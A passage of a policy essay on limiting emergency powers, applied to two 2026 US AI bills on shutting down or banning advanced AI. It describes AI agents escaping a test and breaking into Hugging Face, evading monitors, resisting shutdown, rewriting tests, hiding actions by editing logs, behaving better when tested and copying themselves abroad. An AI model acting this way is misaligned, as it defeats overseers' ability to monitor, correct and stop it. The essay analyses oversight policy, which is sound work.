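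Australia created a similar office in 2010. In 2012 its first holder, Bret Walker, recommended repealing control orders, preventive detention and the intelligence agency's power to detain people for questioning. The government kept all of them at the time, and in 2014 it introduced a bill to abolish the office as unnecessary red tape. It dropped the bill after concern grew about Australians fighting for Islamic State. A reviewer whom the executive can dismiss is a weak protection when it matters most. In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving too few members to issue reports.

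### Courts with deadlines

Judges usually rule too late to shorten an emergency. The Belmarsh prisoners waited three years for a ruling, and the American tariffs lasted a year. A deadline can help if the power lapses when officials miss it.

American surveillance law contains such a rule. In an urgent case the attorney general can approve wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but the government must apply to the special court within seven days. If it doesn't, or if the court refuses, the wiretapping must stop and officials generally can't use what they heard. The deadline was 24 hours in 1978, and Congress extended it to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008.

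South Africa's constitution requires a court to review the detention of anyone held under a state of emergency within ten days. In 2008, France added a check on the president's emergency powers under Article 16 of its constitution. After 30 days, 60 members of either chamber can ask the Constitutional Council whether the crisis continues, and after 60 days the Council must examine the matter on its own initiative. Its opinion does not bind the president, and no president has used Article 16 since de Gaulle.

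Fast rulings aren't always careful. French administrative courts can rule within 48 hours on an urgent claim that the state is violating a basic freedom. In December 2015, the highest of these courts upheld house arrests that officials had imposed on climate activists under the terrorism emergency during the Paris climate summit. A study of the French rulings, as described by Temple University, found that judges applied a weaker standard than the official one to nearly half of the measures. According to *The Pandemic Constitution* (Abiri and Guidi, 2021), judges responded to pandemic emergency measures "incoherently and ineffectively". Deadlines are most useful for narrow questions about one person or one order, which a judge can answer in a week.

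### Exit conditions written in advance

A law can also state what has to happen before a power ends. Under American unemployment insurance, laid-off workers can claim extra weeks of benefits when their state's unemployment rate passes a set level, and the extra weeks stop without a vote when the rate falls. The rate is public, and no official who gains from the program decides when the condition is met.

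A condition for ending emergency powers is weaker when the government controls it. Britain's Parliament limited the Defence of the Realm Act to the duration of the First World War, but a 1918 statute let the government choose the war's legal end date. It chose 31 August 1921, almost three years after the armistice.

British ministers also judged for themselves whether their conditions for lifting the Covid-19 lockdown in 2021 had been met. They published four tests, covering vaccination progress, vaccine effectiveness, pressure on hospitals and new variants. In June they postponed the last step by four weeks because of the Delta variant, and in July they took it. Ministers followed the tests fairly well, but they also wanted to reopen, so the case is weak evidence of how an official who would prefer to keep a power would act.

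Ackerman thinks written conditions alone can't stop a determined president, because lawyers will stretch the words to cover the case and the public will find the president's account of the danger more persuasive than a technical argument about a statute. He expects the conditions to work better when the president has to persuade a legislature that they are met, and the legislature votes again every two months.

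### Deleting data and returning property

An expired power can leave behind databases, land and contracts. Britain stopped requiring people to carry wartime identity cards in 1952, after a judge criticized the police for demanding them in peacetime. But the population register behind the cards stayed in use because the National Health Service had adopted it for its own records.

Governments can also keep land after the original need for it has passed. In 1938 the Air Ministry bought 725 acres at Crichel Down in Dorset for bombing practice. After the war it passed the land to the Ministry of Agriculture, which planned to let it as a single farm and refused to sell it back to the family that had owned much of it. An inquiry criticized the officials, and the minister, Thomas Dugdale, resigned in 1954. Government departments that acquired land by compulsion or the threat of it now generally have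 to offer any surplus back to the former owners at the current price.

Deleting surveillance data can conflict with accountability. After the NSA's bulk collection ended in 2015, the agency had to keep the old phone records temporarily because they were evidence in lawsuits. A sensible rule would immediately bar officials from using the data and require its deletion when the lawsuits end. The ARTICLE ONE Act takes a similar approach to money. When an emergency ended, unspent funds would return to their original purpose and the government would have to end contracts made under the emergency powers, but penalties already incurred would stand.

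### The case against time limits

A deadline can end a control that people still need. In 2007 the United States began requiring plants that hold dangerous chemicals to protect them from terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program, but Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote and it expired. Inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 high-risk plants, which could no longer check workers' names against the government's terrorist watch list. The program was closer to ordinary safety regulation than to emergency rule. A deadline suits such a rule badly because a company that dislikes the rule needs only a delay in renewing it to get rid of it.

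Hard limits can also fail when a government continues emergency restrictions under ordinary law. Poland's constitution allows a state of emergency for up to 90 days and a single extension of up to 60. Ackerman called the gap that such limits can open between law and reality "an invitation to lawlessness". In September 2021 Poland declared an emergency along its border with Belarus, where the Belarusian government was encouraging migrants to cross. The emergency lasted 30 days, plus the one 60-day extension allowed. As it expired, parliament passed an ordinary law that let the interior minister keep journalists and aid workers out of the area. He did so until mid-2022, seven months after the emergency ended, without the government breaking any time limit.

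Renewal can also become routine. Israel's Knesset has regularly extended the state of emergency since 1948, partly because other laws depend on it. Portugal fared better under a constitution that limits each state of emergency to 15 days. Its parliament authorized 15 of them during the pandemic, with a six-month break, and the last ended in April 2021. Many restrictions then continued for a while under a civil protection law.

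When an ordinary law expires, the executive may fill the gap with an emergency power, as presidents did with export controls. Strict emergency rules can also lead the executive to use other powers. *This Time is Different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that early in the pandemic, many governments used executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency. South Africa similarly used a state of disaster.

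Governments also break the limits outright. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations (about 13 percent) unlawful. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2024), a later version of their work, includes emergencies that governments prolonged past the constitutional limit. Dictatorships broke the limits more often, but Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies during the pandemic.

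In the pandemic, governments with more permissive emergency rules were more likely to act unlawfully, which is evidence against the idea that strict limits cause lawbreaking. A limit on one law probably does little unless it also covers the other laws that officials could use. Legislators can reduce the harm from a lapse by putting deadlines on the harshest powers, such as detention or a ban, and leaving inspection and reporting in permanent law.

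### Acting outside the law and asking afterwards

All these designs are based on the view that the law should provide for emergencies. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* contrasts this view with that of writers who think a serious crisis calls for a response outside the law. Oren Gross, who warned that emergency powers become normal, is one of these writers.

In Gross's model, an official who believes that only an illegal act can prevent a disaster may commit it, but must openly admit that it was illegal. The public then decides whether to excuse the official. Legislators can pass a law protecting the official, prosecutors can decline to bring charges, a jury can acquit, or voters can re-elect the official. If none of this happens, the official may go to prison. He argues that this uncertainty makes acting riskier for officials and so discourages them from breaking the law lightly. The ordinary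 law stays as it was, with no new statute to renew and no court precedent of the kind that Justice Jackson feared.

Thomas Jefferson did something like this in 1807. After a British warship attacked an American frigate, he ordered military supplies without Congress's approval while it was in recess. He told Congress when it met, and it agreed to pay.

Ackerman answers that once officials treat lawbreaking as a virtue, they may stir up more panic to keep doing it. Approval after the fact can also go wrong. In 1984 officers of Israel's domestic security service killed two captured bus hijackers and lied to investigators. Two years later the president pardoned the head of the service and several others before any trial, so the public never got to weigh the evidence in court.

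Gross's model also depends on officials being candid, although most prefer legal cover. After September 2001, the Bush administration's lawyers wrote opinions arguing that its harsh interrogation methods were lawful. The model also suits a single act better than a policy that thousands of officials must carry out for years, since few inspectors or police officers would risk prison every day.

### The designs compared

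The ratings in the table refer to evidence that a design makes powers end. A design may still help make a power milder.

| Design | Cause of persistence it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause alone | Inertia | Moderate: several powers lapsed, but most counter-terrorism powers survived |
| Sunset clause with required review | Inertia, and fear of blame | Limited: the phone-records program is the best case, and the Canadian review favored renewal |
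| Quick expiry unless the legislature approves | Inertia | Moderate: it worked in Spain until the deputies granted six months at once; Britain's version is unused |
| Rising majorities | Inertia, and fear of blame | Very weak: South Africa has a simple version and has never used it |
| Separating who declares from who acts | Reuse by the executive | Moderate: a correlation across 850 emergencies, and the Roman record |
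| Independent reviewer | Fear of blame | Weak for ending powers, better for improving them |
| Court review with deadlines | Reuse, and a new baseline | Weak for whole emergencies, better for single orders |
| Exit conditions written in advance | Reuse, and dangers with no agreed end | Weak: good results where the measure is public and officials don't control it |
| Deleting data and returning property | Jobs and budgets, and reuse | Weak: a few cases |
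| No permanent changes during the emergency | A new baseline | Untested |
| Acting outside the law, then seeking approval | A new baseline, especially court precedents | Very weak: a few historical examples |

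## Two AI bills tested against those designs

In 2026 members of Congress introduced two bills that would let the government stop AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act would create an emergency power over individual models, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw a class of them. Neither has become law, and both will expire when this Congress ends in early January. The sponsors of the ban argue that human survival is at stake, but only the Kill Switch Act, whose sponsors mostly talk about accidents that have already happened, would create an emergency power in the full sense.

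### The incident behind the Kill Switch Act

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own. The agent combined GPT-5.6 Sol with a more capable, unreleased model, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability internally by prompting them to attempt complex attacks. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the models broke out of the test environment, and that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised stronger protections for future tests.

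Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives. In their announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they cite OpenAI's escaped models and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law", and say the bill addresses both problems.

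It is doubtful that the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover either case. The bill allows the government to act only on a "covered incident" that happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were in a structured test when they escaped. Government lawyers could answer that the test ended when the models broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part, but a court might disagree. The June case fits even less well. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, and the bill's list of incidents does not include bypassing safeguards.

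### Who the bill covers, and what counts as an incident

The bill covers companies that give others access to an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. TechTarget expects this to limit the law to major developers. If "such technology" means each model separately, the law would not cover a new model in its first year, because the model earned nothing the year before.

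The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could close that gap. It would have to redefine which companies and systems the law covers within 90 days, and again every year. It could also extend the law to much smaller companies without a vote in Congress. It could not change the definition of a covered incident, which takes four forms:

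- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

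The secretary of homeland security can give an order only after determining that one of these events "has occurred". This is the bill's best feature, because two officials who put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent and 10 percent can still agree on whether a model disabled its monitor. An event also points to a particular fault that engineers can find and fix and a court can examine. Some supporters describe a broader power. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. Under the text, a credible risk is a reason for companies to have graduated safeguards ready, but it is not enough for a government order.

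The threshold is low, however, because only one of the four kinds of incident requires harm. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests. It has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended. An official who wanted an incident could probably find one at any large developer in any month. The main limit on the response would then be the requirement that orders be proportionate.

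### Orders and appeals

Before giving an order, the secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and can range from suspending particular accounts to shutting the whole system down. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as it can, and confirm that it has obeyed. Preserving the weights makes a shutdown reversible and lets investigators study what went wrong.

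The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order, but the court has no deadline for ruling. After a hearing, the secretary can fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an order. At that rate, the smallest company covered would lose a year's qualifying revenue in 25 days, so companies would almost certainly obey first and sue afterwards.

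The secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. It also sets no maximum length for an order, no condition for lifting one and no end date for the power itself. A company could repair a fault in a week and still be under the order years later, unless the secretary withdrew it or the court struck it down. The secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the response and rule on the company's petition. The two officials the secretary consults also work for the president.

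Two smaller gaps would make the power easier to reuse. Companies must be able to suspend any account that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service, and an order can require them to do so. A secretary could use an incident at one developer to cut off users who had little to do with it. The proportionality rule also requires the secretary to weigh only the incident, not what a shutdown would do to a hospital that relies on the model. CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules, but not when the secretary issues an order.

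Even so, the bill is better than the law the government used in June. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent framework for when to use it. The bill at least has a published trigger, a named court and a report to Congress. But it would not stop the Commerce Department from sending another export-control letter, and a president could pick whichever law had fewer limits, much as British ministers did when they ordered the 2020 lockdown under the looser of two laws.

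### The case for speed and the critics' case

The sponsors' main argument is that no law requires developers to keep a working way to stop their own systems. Lieu also wants the government to have "clear authority and process" so that officials don't have to improvise in a crisis. His office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that voters support the technical requirement, but weaker evidence that they support the power to order a shutdown.

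*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains why an order might have to take effect at once. In one of its scenarios, a company uses AI to make its own research two or three times faster, and then about ten times faster. The system learns to deceive the people testing it, and the employees who are alarmed don't know which government office to call. If an appeal suspended the order, the system would have several more days to copy itself elsewhere. The paper also recommends setting triggers in advance, staffing a hotline and running drills.

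The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident, which is slow where speed matters most. Research running at ten times the normal pace would make five months of normal progress in that time. An order also binds only the company, and if a system has already copied itself to servers abroad, its developer can't switch off the copy.

Some critics think the switch itself is dangerous. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares it to an encryption chip that the Clinton administration promoted in 1993, which gave the government a way to listen in. The Clipper Chip failed after a researcher found a flaw in it and buyers stayed away. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a similar case. A standard shutdown mechanism could be a target for hackers, but the bill leaves the switch with the company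 and gives the government no direct access. Companies that host their own models can already turn them off, as Anthropic did within hours in June.

Kevin Frazier objects instead that officials will get used to emergency powers over AI before there is an emergency. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) adds that lawmakers have not made clear who should use a kill switch, what it would turn off or when that would be justified. The worry is reasonable given public opinion, since the paper cites a poll taken after the summer's incidents in which half of American adults wanted a pause in AI development.

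The Kill Switch Act applies only after an incident, so this objection is weaker against it than against a power based on forecasts. But its threshold is so low that officials could issue many small orders over minor incidents, and each would make the next seem more ordinary. Frazier's argument is less persuasive as a reason to have no statute at all. The June shutdown happened without one, and a published power with limits is easier to end than an unpublished understanding between officials and companies, like the reviews that developed around Executive Order 14409.

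### Clauses that would repair the Kill Switch Act

The following clauses would fill the gaps while leaving the power to act immediately:

- **Reporting.** A company must report an incident still under way within 24 hours, and any other incident within 15 days.
- **Length.** An order ends after 20 days. The D.C. Circuit may extend it by up to 30 days at a time if the government shows that the danger remains. If the government applies before the deadline, the order stays in force until the court rules, which it must do within ten days.
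- **Lifting.** Every order must name the fault and describe a test that would show the company has fixed it. A laboratory independent of the company and the government runs the test. If the system passes, the order ends two days later unless the court extends it.
- **Petitions.** The secretary must answer a petition in writing within five days, or the order ends.
- **Harm to users.** The secretary must weigh the harm that an order would do to hospitals, utilities and other users, and may suspend only accounts connected with the incident.
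- **Openness.** Congress receives a report within seven days of an order, and the public receives a version within 30.
- **No way around.** The government may not use export controls to shut down a model over a fault that this law covers, or issue a new order over the same incident without new evidence.
- **End date.** The power to give orders ends after three years unless Congress renews it in a bill about nothing else. Congress must hold the vote at least six months before the deadline. Companies' duties to report incidents and to be able to shut their systems down have no end date.

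The 20-day limit comes from a Cato Institute proposal for national emergency declarations that Congress has not approved. Here a court decides on extensions because it only has to judge whether one company has fixed one fault. Whether the government should have the power at all is a question for Congress. The length clause follows the American wiretapping rule, under which a power lapses if officials miss their deadline. A slow court could still prolong an order, but that seems better than restarting a dangerous system because a judge ruled late.

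### One invented incident, day by day

Suppose an invented company, Northgate, sells a model called Heron to 40 million users. A shipping firm tells an agent built on Heron to cut the firm's computing bill. The agent breaks into a supplier's cloud account, runs the firm's work there for free and edits the logs to hide it. The damage is about $3 million and nobody is hurt. This is a covered incident because the agent hid its actions from a monitor and pursued a goal that nobody intended. Northgate reports it the same day, and the secretary orders a full shutdown.

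| Day | Bill as introduced | Repaired bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Northgate shuts Heron down everywhere, saves the weights and tells users. | Northgate does the same, but hospitals get two days to move to an earlier model. The order names the fault (agents can edit their own logs) and the test (no tampering in 10,000 trials). |
| 2 | Northgate petitions to bring Heron back without its agent features. Heron stays off. | Northgate files the same petition. Heron stays off. |
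| 7 | The secretary has not replied, which counts as a refusal. | The secretary has to reply to keep the order. The reply lets ordinary chat resume but keeps agents off. Congress gets its report. |
| 10 | Northgate finishes a fix that stops agents from changing their logs. Nobody has to look at it. | The laboratory starts testing the fix. |
| 15 | Heron is still off. | Agents have tampered with no logs in 10,000 trials, so Heron passes. |
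| 17 | Heron is still off. | The order ends and agents return. |
| 60 | This is Northgate's last day to ask the D.C. Circuit for review. | The order has been over for 43 days. |
| 365 | The order is still in force unless the secretary has withdrawn it or the court has struck it down. Congress may still be waiting for a report. | The public report has been out for 11 months. |

A reasonable secretary might lift the order on day 17 under either version of the bill. The repairs matter more when an official wants something else from the company, as in June, when Anthropic made commitments about future models before the controls ended. Northgate would be in the same weak position under the introduced bill, but under the repaired bill it could refuse to bargain and take the test.

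Now suppose the fix fails and agents tamper with the logs in 40 of the 10,000 trials. The government takes this result to the court before day 20, and the court extends the order. The agents stay off until Heron passes, so the time limit has not forced anyone to switch a dangerous system back on.

The test is the weakest part of the design. If no tampering occurs in 10,000 trials, the true rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000, but that could still mean up to 300 cases per million uses. The estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and a model that detects a test may behave better in it. The court would need to hear about these limits, and the government should be able to argue that a particular test is no longer good enough.

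### When an end date is itself dangerous

If a threat lasts for decades, a power that expires every three years could be missing when the country needs it. Congress has let powers lapse over largely unrelated disputes, as it did with section 702 surveillance in June 2026. If a renewal came 60 days late once in a three-year term, an incident striking at a random time would have about a 1 in 18 chance of falling in the gap. That chance is tolerable for a hacked cloud account, but it is a serious risk if the incident might be the start of an irreversible loss of control.

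The repaired bill reduces the danger in several ways. Orders already in force would run to their own end dates. Companies would still have to be able to shut their systems down, and most would want to if a model were attacking people. Congress would vote early enough to have six months to recover if the vote failed. The ban on using export controls would expire with the rest of the power, so the president could use that cruder tool again. This is also a weakness, because a president who preferred the export law might be happy to let the new one lapse.

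On balance, a power to shut down one company's model should still have an end date. Supporters would have to explain how officials have used the power when it came up for a renewal vote, and the duties that matter most for safety are permanent anyway. The case for an end date is weaker for a ban on building something that could kill everyone.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced their bill on 23 September. Some employees of AI companies endorsed it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes one of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an "existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of the present course.

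According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or that could devise and execute a way to destroy humanity or leave it powerless. An earlier summary, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader, covering systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so.

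The introduced text is also broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes a clause on "precursor" characteristics, meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has any one of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers. The sponsors say that today's models can do both. Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill, but its point follows from the sponsors' own description. If the clause means what it appears to mean, the bill would outlaw leading models already in use, and people who recklessly broke it could face up to 20 years in prison.

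The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting rule. A new cabinet department would write safety rules, and companies would then need a charter from it to build or sell advanced AI.

### Why a ban is not an emergency power

A permanent ban passed by Congress does not depend on an official declaring an emergency. It applies to everyone all the time, and prosecutors have to prove a violation to a jury. Voters know from the start that it is meant to last, so keeping it in force until 2050 would break no promise, whereas a 20-day shutdown order that lasted that long would be a failure. The sponsors compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and few people object that the law against private nuclear weapons has no end date.

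Critics of the ban therefore have to oppose it as a bad law rather than as an emergency that will never end. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who has long criticized AI companies, does this in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He accepts that a temporary pause of several years may be necessary and wants an AI agency, but he opposes a permanent ban that only one country adopts. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, though it could not guarantee any.

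If superintelligence is as dangerous as the sponsors believe, an end date on the ban would be hard to defend, because a single lapse might be enough to cause disaster. Regular public review would suit the ban better, and Congress could still repeal the law if the evidence changed. The precursor clause needs more safeguards because it covers existing products based on what they could lead to. Congress should at least define the six traits precisely and vote on them again after a few years.

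The pause is closer to an emergency measure. Its sponsors call it temporary and justify it by urgency, so it matters how it ends. According to Stan, it ends when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. That is an improvement on the moratorium on new data centers that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reports that the moratorium would last until Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates" it.

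But the condition depends on how quickly the government can build a department, not on whether AI has become safer, and officials control when it is met. Few large agencies are ever fully staffed, and a president who wanted to keep the pause could leave posts empty or delay the rules. One who disliked it could hire quickly and write weak rules. Opponents in the Senate could also delay confirming the department's leaders. The Senate did not confirm the first director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau until July 2013, three years after Congress created the agency.

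A fixed end date would solve this problem, but AI companies could then end the pause by delaying the department until time ran out. A better rule would end the pause for each developer separately. Any company whose system passed published safety tests could resume work on it, even if the department still had vacancies, and Congress would have to vote every year to continue the pause for the rest.
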